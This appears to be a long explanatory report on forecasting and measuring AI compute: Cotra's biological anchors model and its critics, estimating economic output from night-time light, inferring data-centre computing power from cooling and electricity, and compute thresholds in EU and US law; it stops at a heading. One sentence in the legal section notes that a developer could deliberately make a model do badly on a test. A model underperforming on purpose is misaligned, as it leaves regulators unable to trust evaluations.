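10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a somewhat lower median, 3 × 10³⁴.

An error in the model's estimated FLOP/s has a large effect on the estimate of training compute, because FLOP/s affects the formula twice. A model that needs ten times the FLOP/s also has ten times the parameters, and so needs 10^0.8 times the examples. Its training compute is therefore 10^1.8, or about 63, times as large.

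### Six anchors

The three horizon ranges give three "anchors", and Cotra added three more that use other biological quantities.

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
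| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

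To estimate the total computation performed by nervous systems over evolution, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any moment for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The weights are Cotra's judgements, but she also used some evidence from AI itself. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. If a transformative model needed only slightly more, some company would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

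Cotra also applied the formula to animals. She guessed that a network would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP/s, to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. If each training example lasted an hour, training the network would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. Under the genome anchor, the same training would cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and had not come close, so she counted their failure as evidence against the genome anchor.

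### From FLOP to a date

Cotra projected three trends to turn these requirements into dates, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

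Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

### The evidence on how machines compare with biology

Cotra's calculation depends heavily on the factors of 10 and 1,000 that she used to convert from brains to machines. Part of the support for them came from outside computing, where Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, compared organs with devices that do similar work. By his rough figures, a dialysis machine uses about 170 watts on average, while a kidney uses perhaps half a watt. Solar panels capture slightly more of the sun's energy than leaves do, but they take thousands of times as long to recover the energy used to make them.

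In Cotra's summary of these comparisons, devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and making them costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. She thought running a model was more like an organ's energy use, and the computation in a lifetime of learning was more like the cost of making the organ. Her two factors are at the low end of these ranges.

Christiano's list is short, and he did not claim that it was representative. Its computing entry compares a graphics chip with a brain assumed to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it cannot independently support a conversion that starts from the same assumption. The choice of measure matters too. AI Impacts (2020) compared flying animals with aircraft and found that engineers beat evolution on mass times distance per unit of energy. Even a much longer list would show only how organs and devices compare in general, not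 how a neural network compares with a brain in useful work per FLOP.

On Cotra's assumptions, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She thought this was not obviously wrong, but it is hard to say what would have disproved it, because GPT-3's abilities, such as writing an essay, are difficult to compare with a mouse's, such as finding food in a field. Bees allow a more direct comparison because researchers can give them and neural networks similar tasks, so an intern at Open Philanthropy looked for a task that both had attempted.

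In an experiment published in 2004, Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to enter a maze, look at a picture and then fly to the matching picture among four. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. They did about as well when the correct picture was only of the same kind as the first, such as another landscape. The intern compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues had published in 2019. After seeing one example from each of five categories, the network put new images in the right category 73% of the time.

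The network uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. The intern estimated that the relevant third of a bee's brain performs 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and that the choice takes five seconds, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. By these estimates, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the network, whereas Cotra had assumed that machines would need ten times as much as brains. Putting the new ratio into her model moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. The intern thought the result was too uncertain to justify such a large change and suggested 2045.

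The estimate for the bee is very rough, because the five seconds is a guess and the FLOP/s figure assumes that bee neurons work like human ones. The network can only classify images, while the bee also uses its brain to fly, navigate and forage. Allowing a factor of 50 for this would reduce the bee's disadvantage from 1,000 to 20. The comparison also covers only the computation used to perform the task. Bees learn from far fewer examples than networks do, and most of the FLOP in Cotra's forecast go into learning.

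### Whether brains and machines share a usable ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks no ratio of this kind can be useful. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues this through an imagined dialogue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, so the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He argues that the same is true of computation.

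One reason is that neurons are slow. Most fire no more than 200 times per second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in a row each second. It can also do parallel work one piece at a time, but a parallel machine generally cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Some tasks that require a huge number of operations in a brain may therefore require few on a chip.

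How much computing power AGI requires depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. According to Yudkowsky, the arrival of AGI depends on the available computing power, the state of knowledge, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but he writes that "we know almost nothing" about how much is required. In the formula C = k · P^a, this means that k is unknown for machines, and measuring the brain does not reveal it.

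Cotra allowed for growing knowledge. Her anchors estimate the computation needed with 2020 methods, and she assumed that better algorithms would reduce it each year. Yudkowsky expected discoveries too large and sudden to fit such a trend.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, defended the report. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how developers will build transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the weaknesses critics pointed out but still finds the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

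Setting an upper limit on training compute requires assuming only that machines are not less efficient than brains by more than a stated factor, while a precise estimate requires knowing the actual ratio. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a different ratio mostly suggest that machines could need less computation than brains do, so they undermine Cotra's median much more than her upper limit. Karnofsky grants that someone who expects AI soon for unrelated reasons need not change their mind because of the report. The limit on FLOP becomes a limit on dates only if computation keeps getting cheaper, and the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole forecast rested on this assumption.

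### Why the date was too late

In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, and her median forecast was 2050. By 2022, she had moved the median to 2040 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, reran the model with his own inputs, and his *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period. He thought the model overconfident, partly because Cotra had entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers with no uncertainty.

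The blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecast with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ requires about a 300-billion-fold increase in effective compute. That would take 21 years at the rate Cotra expected and 11 at the measured rate, moving the date from 2041 to 2031. In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

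Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she expected to multiply effective compute by 1.3 a year, while the measured figure was 3.0. She had calibrated her estimate on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown had found in 2020 that these needed 44 times less computation to reach a fixed score than seven years earlier, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task that no model could yet do. The image test was an easy task, and according to Alexander, later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

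Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly matters, since using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. The forecast date is therefore a poor test of the biological ratios. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a hundredfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by only two years. Even a thousandfold error in the model's speed, which the formula turns into a 250,000-fold error in training compute, shifts the date by little more than five years.

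### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. If raw compute kept growing at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, each of these FLOP would be equivalent to about 730 FLOP in 2020, so the largest runs would use roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's units. This is a rough extrapolation, and a slightly different growth rate would change the result by a factor of several.

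At that size, the largest runs are 30 times above the lifetime anchor's adjusted median. AI has not raised world growth to near 30% a year. This counts against the anchor, but not decisively, because Cotra had given it a long tail of higher values. The runs are about 1/30 of the short-horizon median and 1/100,000 of the medium-horizon one, so they provide little evidence about whether those amounts of compute would be enough.

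The models' abilities are better evidence about the horizon. Alexander cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, whose measurements in early 2026 showed them completing software tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. Models have since passed the full-day mark. He concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that last seconds and AGI has not arrived. But the length of the tasks a model can do doesn't show how long its training examples needed to be. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allows for models that learn mostly from short examples and then handle long tasks. Today's models support that anchor if they learned their longer tasks this way, but they support a longer horizon if developers had to train them extensively on long tasks.

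The ratio between brains and machines is even harder to test, because different combinations of inputs give the same total. Suppose a transformative model appears after a training run worth 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, exactly the short-horizon median. That would be consistent with Cotra's tenfold ratio, but also with a model that does a hundredth of the computation per second she assumed and learns from examples 4,000 times as long.

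## Energy use as a measure of economic output and of machine cognition

Economists have long estimated output from energy use, and they can check those estimates in countries with good statistics. Until 2005, the US Federal Reserve based its monthly index of industrial production partly on how much electricity utilities delivered to industry (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, 2012). The International Monetary Fund concluded from electricity data that Jamaica's economy grew by about 3% a year in the 1990s, compared with an official 0.3%, and attributed the gap to unrecorded business. But the data would also fit an economy that had started using more electricity per dollar of output.

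### Measuring growth by night-time light

Henderson and his co-authors used artificial light at night, a sign of energy use that satellites can record almost anywhere. US Air Force weather satellites, built to detect moonlit clouds, also detect the lights of towns. The archive of their data contains a brightness value from 0 to 63 for each patch of land, about a square kilometre in size, for every year since 1992.

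Brightness is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh averages 2.0 and Canada 0.9, because most of Canada is empty. Henderson and colleagues compared each country only with its own past. This removes k from the formula C = k · P^a, since a country that always emits little light for its income does so in both of the years being compared. The remaining exponent, a, is what economists call an elasticity, here the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1% change in light.

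Across 170 countries, the elasticity of GDP with respect to light between 1992–93 and 2005–06 was 0.32. If light grew 10% more in one country than in another, its GDP would be expected to grow about 3% more. Light growth accounted for 28% of the variation in GDP growth. In a separate comparison of 128 countries, electricity consumption predicted GDP about as well as light did, but electricity data were missing for 14 of the 30 countries with the worst GDP statistics.

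The figure of 0.32 needs careful reading, because both measurements contain errors. The model behind it has two equations:

reported GDP growth = true growth + error

light growth = β · true growth + noise

The noise includes faults in the satellite data and real differences between economies. For example, a new steel mill adds more light than a software firm with the same output. For poorer countries, Henderson and colleagues estimated β at about 1.15, so light grows slightly faster than income. Turning that around would suggest that 1% more light means 0.87% more GDP. But most of the variation in light growth is noise, so the best prediction is much smaller:

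elasticity = (1/β) · β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

With their values for the variance of true growth (σ_y² = 0.054) and of the noise (σ_x² = 0.128), the elasticity is about 0.31. A better satellite would reduce the noise and raise the elasticity, even if nothing on the ground had changed. Gibson reports in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* that data from newer satellites had 80% more predictive power for GDP in a comparison of almost 300 European regions.

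Henderson and colleagues then took a weighted average of the official growth rate and the rate predicted from light for each of 30 countries whose statistics the World Bank had rated 3 or lower out of 10. The best weights depend on how much of the official figures is error, which can't be calculated from the data because there is one more unknown than there are equations. The researchers therefore assumed that 90% of the variation in reported growth was real in the 83 low- and middle-income countries with better statistics. This gave the official figures of the other 30 a weight of 48%. If they had assumed 60%, the weight would have been 26%.

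Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year, while the estimate from light was 3.3% and the combined estimate was 6.5%. For Burundi, the official figure was −0.7% and the combined estimate was 1.1%. Neither country has an accurate figure to check these estimates against, but there was reason to doubt the official ones, since Burundi had been through a civil war and Myanmar's government had reasons to exaggerate.

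The comparability assumption is that light and true GDP are related in the same way in all 113 countries. Henderson and colleagues found that the elasticity differed by 0.096 between the two groups, with a standard error of 0.091. That is consistent with no difference, but also with one above 0.2, which would be large next to an elasticity of 0.33. They left out rich countries partly because the elasticity there seemed to be 0.144 lower, but the standard error was 0.143, so this evidence of a difference is statistically no stronger than that for the two groups. Their other reasons included northern lights and city centres too bright for the sensor.

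### Borrowing the elasticity for other places

Later researchers applied the figure of 0.3 far outside the original data. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues studied India's sudden withdrawal of most of its banknotes in 2016. They found a 12-point fall in light and multiplied it by 0.3 to estimate a 3.6-point fall in output. But the 0.3 came from annual data on whole countries, and they applied it to quarterly data on districts from a newer satellite system. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) lists 20 studies that borrow an elasticity in this way.

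Gibson, Kim and Li checked the practice in China, Indonesia and the United States, which publish GDP figures for small areas. In China and Indonesia, the elasticity was higher for provinces than for the counties or districts inside them, and higher in cities than elsewhere. In the United States both patterns were reversed, and light has been falling while GDP grows. The elasticity depends even more on the kind of comparison. In studies of US and Chinese states, provinces and counties, it is close to 1 when researchers compare places with each other but usually below 0.1 when they compare a place with its own past, so no single correction could cover all these cases.

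This seems to be because satellites mainly detect newly lit land. Across US counties, the elasticity of GDP was nine times as large for the area lit as for its brightness. Gibson and colleagues imagine Iowa farmers whose incomes rise with grain prices. If the farmers eat out more often, the local diner may stay open later and light a few outdoor tables, which a satellite passing at 1:30 a.m. would miss. If they buy winter homes in Arizona, the satellite would detect the new street lights there.

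Economists still disagree about how much the relation varies. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found substantial differences between countries. A World Bank paper, *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, reports an elasticity of 1.55 for emerging and developing economies, with only small deviations between groups of countries. Both findings could be right, since differences between countries can average out within a group. The 1.55 estimate allows for measurement error in the light data, so it is not directly comparable with 0.3.

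### False statistics or a different ratio

A government can alter its GDP figures but not a foreign satellite's images, so comparing the two can help detect manipulation. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared the light in such images with reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and classified the countries by an index of political freedom. The same growth in light went with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when its economy grew by 2%.

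The difficulty is that light and reported GDP reveal only a product:

observed elasticity = true elasticity × exaggeration

Suppose the observed elasticity is 0.30 in democracies and 0.405 in autocracies. If the true elasticity is 0.30 everywhere, autocracies exaggerate by 35%. If the true elasticity in autocracies is 0.35, they exaggerate by 16%. They report honestly if it is 0.405, perhaps because their growth comes from industries that emit little light. More data of the same kind would not help choose between these explanations.

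Martinez first checked whether other differences between the countries could explain the gap, such as level of development, economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification, and found that none of them did. He then looked at when the gap was largest. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (April 2018), lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. A government has more to gain from exaggerating at these times, while there is no obvious reason for a country's mix of industries to change just before an election.

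The election result is the most persuasive, because the other two may have innocent explanations. Countries often lose aid because they have become richer, and their industries may be changing too. The relation between light and GDP may also differ in bad years. In US counties, Gibson and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.14 when light rose and 0.22 when it fell, although Henderson and colleagues found no such asymmetry across countries.

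The estimate still assumes that no unmeasured difference affects the true elasticity. It also assumes that democracies report growth honestly, which they may not. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) presents evidence that democratic governments overstate growth too, and that their support in the polls then rises. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, a 35% gap would mean that autocracies overstated it by about 42%. Since 35% is an average, it cannot be used to correct any one country's figures.

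### From watts to brain-equivalents

Official GDP figures, however unreliable, at least give economists something to compare with the light data. No such figure exists for the total amount of thinking that machines do. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates it from energy alone. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the power they command. Sharma's preprint is one author's illustration and not an established measure, but it sets out every step. The two formulas are

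C = f · P · η

N = C / C_brain

P is a civilisation's total power in watts, f is the share used for computing, and η is the number of operations per joule. Multiplying the three gives C, the civilisation's computing power in FLOP/s. Dividing C by the FLOP/s of one brain gives N, the number of "brain-equivalents". Sharma uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, although published estimates vary far more widely.

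For 2024, he starts from the 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity that the world's data centres used. He divides by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overhead, assumes 5% to 30% of the rest went to AI, and takes η to be 10¹² FLOP per joule. The table repeats the calculation.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Average power of all data centres (415 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours) | 47 GW | 47 GW |
| After dividing by 1.3 | 36 GW | 36 GW |
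| AI's share (5% or 30%) | 1.8 GW | 11 GW |
| FLOP/s at 10¹² per joule | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each | 180,000 | 1.1 million |
| Brain-equivalents at 10¹⁷ (low) or 10¹⁵ (high) | 18,000 | 11 million |

The FLOP/s figures match Sharma's, but his range of brain-equivalents does not follow from them. He gives 10⁵ to 10⁷, which he attributes to uncertainty about the brain. That uncertainty explains the upper end, but the lower end should be nearer 10⁴. He seems to have calculated the lower end by combining the low estimate of AI's share with his central figure for the brain. Elsewhere, he writes that the Earth already supplies "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents. That fits his calculation for a world that spends 1% of its energy on computing, but data centres used about 0.24% in 2024, and AI used only part of that.

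Sharma also allowed for cooling twice, first as part of the reason for choosing 10¹² FLOP per joule and again by dividing by 1.3. Correcting this would raise every result by at most 30%, which is small compared with the sixfold range for AI's share and the hundredfold range for the brain.

AI's share is the easiest input to improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, well above the 2.4 to 14 GW that Sharma's shares imply for 2024 before overhead. The figures are not directly comparable, because AI grew quickly between the two dates and capacity is the most a site can draw, while Sharma's figure is an average. Still, the comparison suggests the upper part of his range is more realistic.

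N would be hard to interpret even if the energy figure were perfect. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a rough yardstick for raw capacity and does not claim that a million of them amount to a million minds. His efficiency comparison is also hard to interpret, because it relies on an assumed range for the brain's FLOP/s rather than a measurement. He divides that range by 20 watts to get 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, far more than computers achieve.

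### Working out what a data centre can compute

The same conversion from watts to FLOP/s has a more practical use. AI companies often don't disclose how many chips a site contains, so outsiders estimate the number from the buildings. Permits and planning documents may list substations and backup generators, and satellite images show cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere count the cooling units and estimate from their type and size how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the power the site can use.

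Suppose the images show 125 cooling units that can each remove a megawatt of heat, and 25 of them are spares. The site can then run at about 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips themselves use about 40% of the power in such a data centre, which is 40 MW here. An Nvidia B200, a chip introduced in 2024, draws about a kilowatt, so 40 MW could power about 40,000 of them.

Sharma lists the B200's peak as about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but this counts operations that the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Most training cannot use that shortcut, so 2 × 10¹⁵ is a fairer figure. If the chips achieve 40% of it in practice, the site performs

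40,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

or 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every joule that enters the site. Sharma's figure after overhead is 2.4 times as high.

The least certain step is usually deciding which chip to assume. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so an analyst who assumes the latest chips at a site full of three-year-old ones would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.7. The number format matters even more. Chips can do many more operations per joule on less precise numbers, and these operations are all counted in FLOP even though they aren't the same amount of work. In Sharma's table, the supercomputer El Capitan performs 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule on 64-bit numbers, while Nvidia's R200, a 2026 chip, has a peak about 400 times higher on 4-bit numbers.

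Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, also varies. Meta reported 38% to 43% when training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Utilisation is often lower when a model is serving users, because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Electricity use does not reliably reflect this difference, since a chip still draws power while waiting for data.

Power use also doesn't show what the computing is for. At Sharma's efficiency figure, a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, his estimate for the largest runs of 2026, uses 83 gigawatt-hours. A 1.2 GW site running all year uses enough electricity for about 126 such runs. The site could be training one much larger model, running thousands of small experiments, or answering users' questions, and its cooling units would look the same in each case.

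### American ratios and Chinese chips

Most of these ratios come from American chips. US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best of them and from using the most advanced factories to make their own, so Chinese data centres may get much less computing from the same power. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72:

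| System | Peak FLOP/s (16-bit) | Power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 559 kW | 5.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 145 kW | 1.2 × 10¹² |

An analyst who applied Nvidia's ratio of computing power to electricity use to a building full of Huawei's machines would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.3. The analyst could make a similar mistake even knowing that the chips are American, because Nvidia's chips also differ from one another. Nvidia designed the H20 to run slower, for the Chinese market, and by its specifications it performs about a quarter as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100 sold elsewhere.

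In the formula C = k · P^a, these are differences in k, so they can be corrected for by testing one machine of each type. It is harder to find out which machines a site contains, since a Chinese company may use Huawei chips, H20s and older or smuggled Nvidia chips together. The correction also goes out of date. The 40% annual improvement is for AI hardware in general, and Chinese chips may improve faster or slower.

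### Where physics sets a limit

The link between heat and electricity is the firmest in the chain. A site cannot use more power for long than its cooling can remove as heat, although it can use less. Physics constrains the next step, from electricity to computation, much less tightly. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature. Even if one FLOP took 10,000 erasures, the limit would be 35,000 times Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule. In practice, the limit depends on the best chips anyone can make and obtain. No physical law fixes how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain, or how much capability a given number of FLOP/s provides.

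Power is therefore more useful for ruling out large amounts of computing than for measuring them. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a 10 MW site would need almost a year for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 100 MW site about five weeks. Inspectors who found only the smaller site could be fairly confident that nobody had completed such a run there in a month, whatever its owner said. They would need to base the calculation on the most efficient chips available and update it as chips improve.

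The limit applies to a single site, but a developer could spread a training run over several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. That expectation is plausible because the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If efficiency also improves by 40% a year, the computing power of the largest site would grow about 3.2-fold annually.

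Training runs may grow faster than that. In Sharma's slowest scenario, they grow 3.5-fold a year until 2035, or about 80,000-fold in nine years. He allows the energy per run to rise 100- to 1,000-fold, so efficiency has to improve roughly a hundredfold. At 40% a year it would improve only 21-fold, and the largest run of 2035 would need about 330 TWh, nearly four-fifths of what all the world's data centres used in 2024.

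## Training-compute thresholds in law

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate most closely. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP takes on extra legal duties, regardless of the model's capabilities. Lawmakers could judge how compute relates to capability only from the models that existed at the time, but the rules apply to models that developers build years later with different methods.

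### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A provider can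 argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Digital Omnibus law changed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mentions no change to the compute threshold.

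In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump later revoked the order, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for general-purpose models, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

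New York started with a broader definition. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and any model distilled from one of these (trained to imitate it) at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). In March 2026 an amendment replaced this definition with California's thresholds. Neither Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* nor National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions distillation in describing the final version. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

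### The models behind the numbers

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the trade site PPC Land (2025) republished, show how officials arrived at it. An annex lists eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest had read 3.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text, typically a short word or part of one). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

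6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The annex has no such list for 10²⁵, but the dates suggest which models lawmakers had in mind. The EU's institutions agreed on the Act in December 2023. PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵, according to data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore separated the newest and largest models from nearly all earlier ones.

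The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was twice the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. No known model in 2023 had used that much compute, so nobody could have observed what such a model could do. In the language of surrogate endpoints, the target was outside the range of the source data from the beginning.

### From compute to risk

Lawmakers are interested in compute because they are interested in risk, and several steps lie in between. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set them out as a chain of correlations:

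training compute → loss → capability → risk

Experiments have shown that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on practical tasks, but less regularly. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others performance has appeared to jump suddenly. Capability is an even less reliable guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions can cope with the damage.

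The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each step in such a chain. Suppose each quantity depends linearly, with some noise, on only the one before it, and each of the three correlations is 0.8. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only 26% of the variation in risk. If each correlation is 0.9, compute accounts for 53%. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still think it is the best one available for first deciding which models to examine.

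The reasons for using compute thresholds are mostly practical. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute, so the thresholds largely exempt small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental. A developer could deliberately let a model do badly on a test, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model.

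Measuring the compute is also fairly simple. The EU guidelines let providers multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them at 50% utilisation would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days:

10,000 × (2 × 10⁶ seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The guidelines allow estimates of training compute to be off by 30% in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how capable the resulting model will be. They also count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

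### Reasoning training

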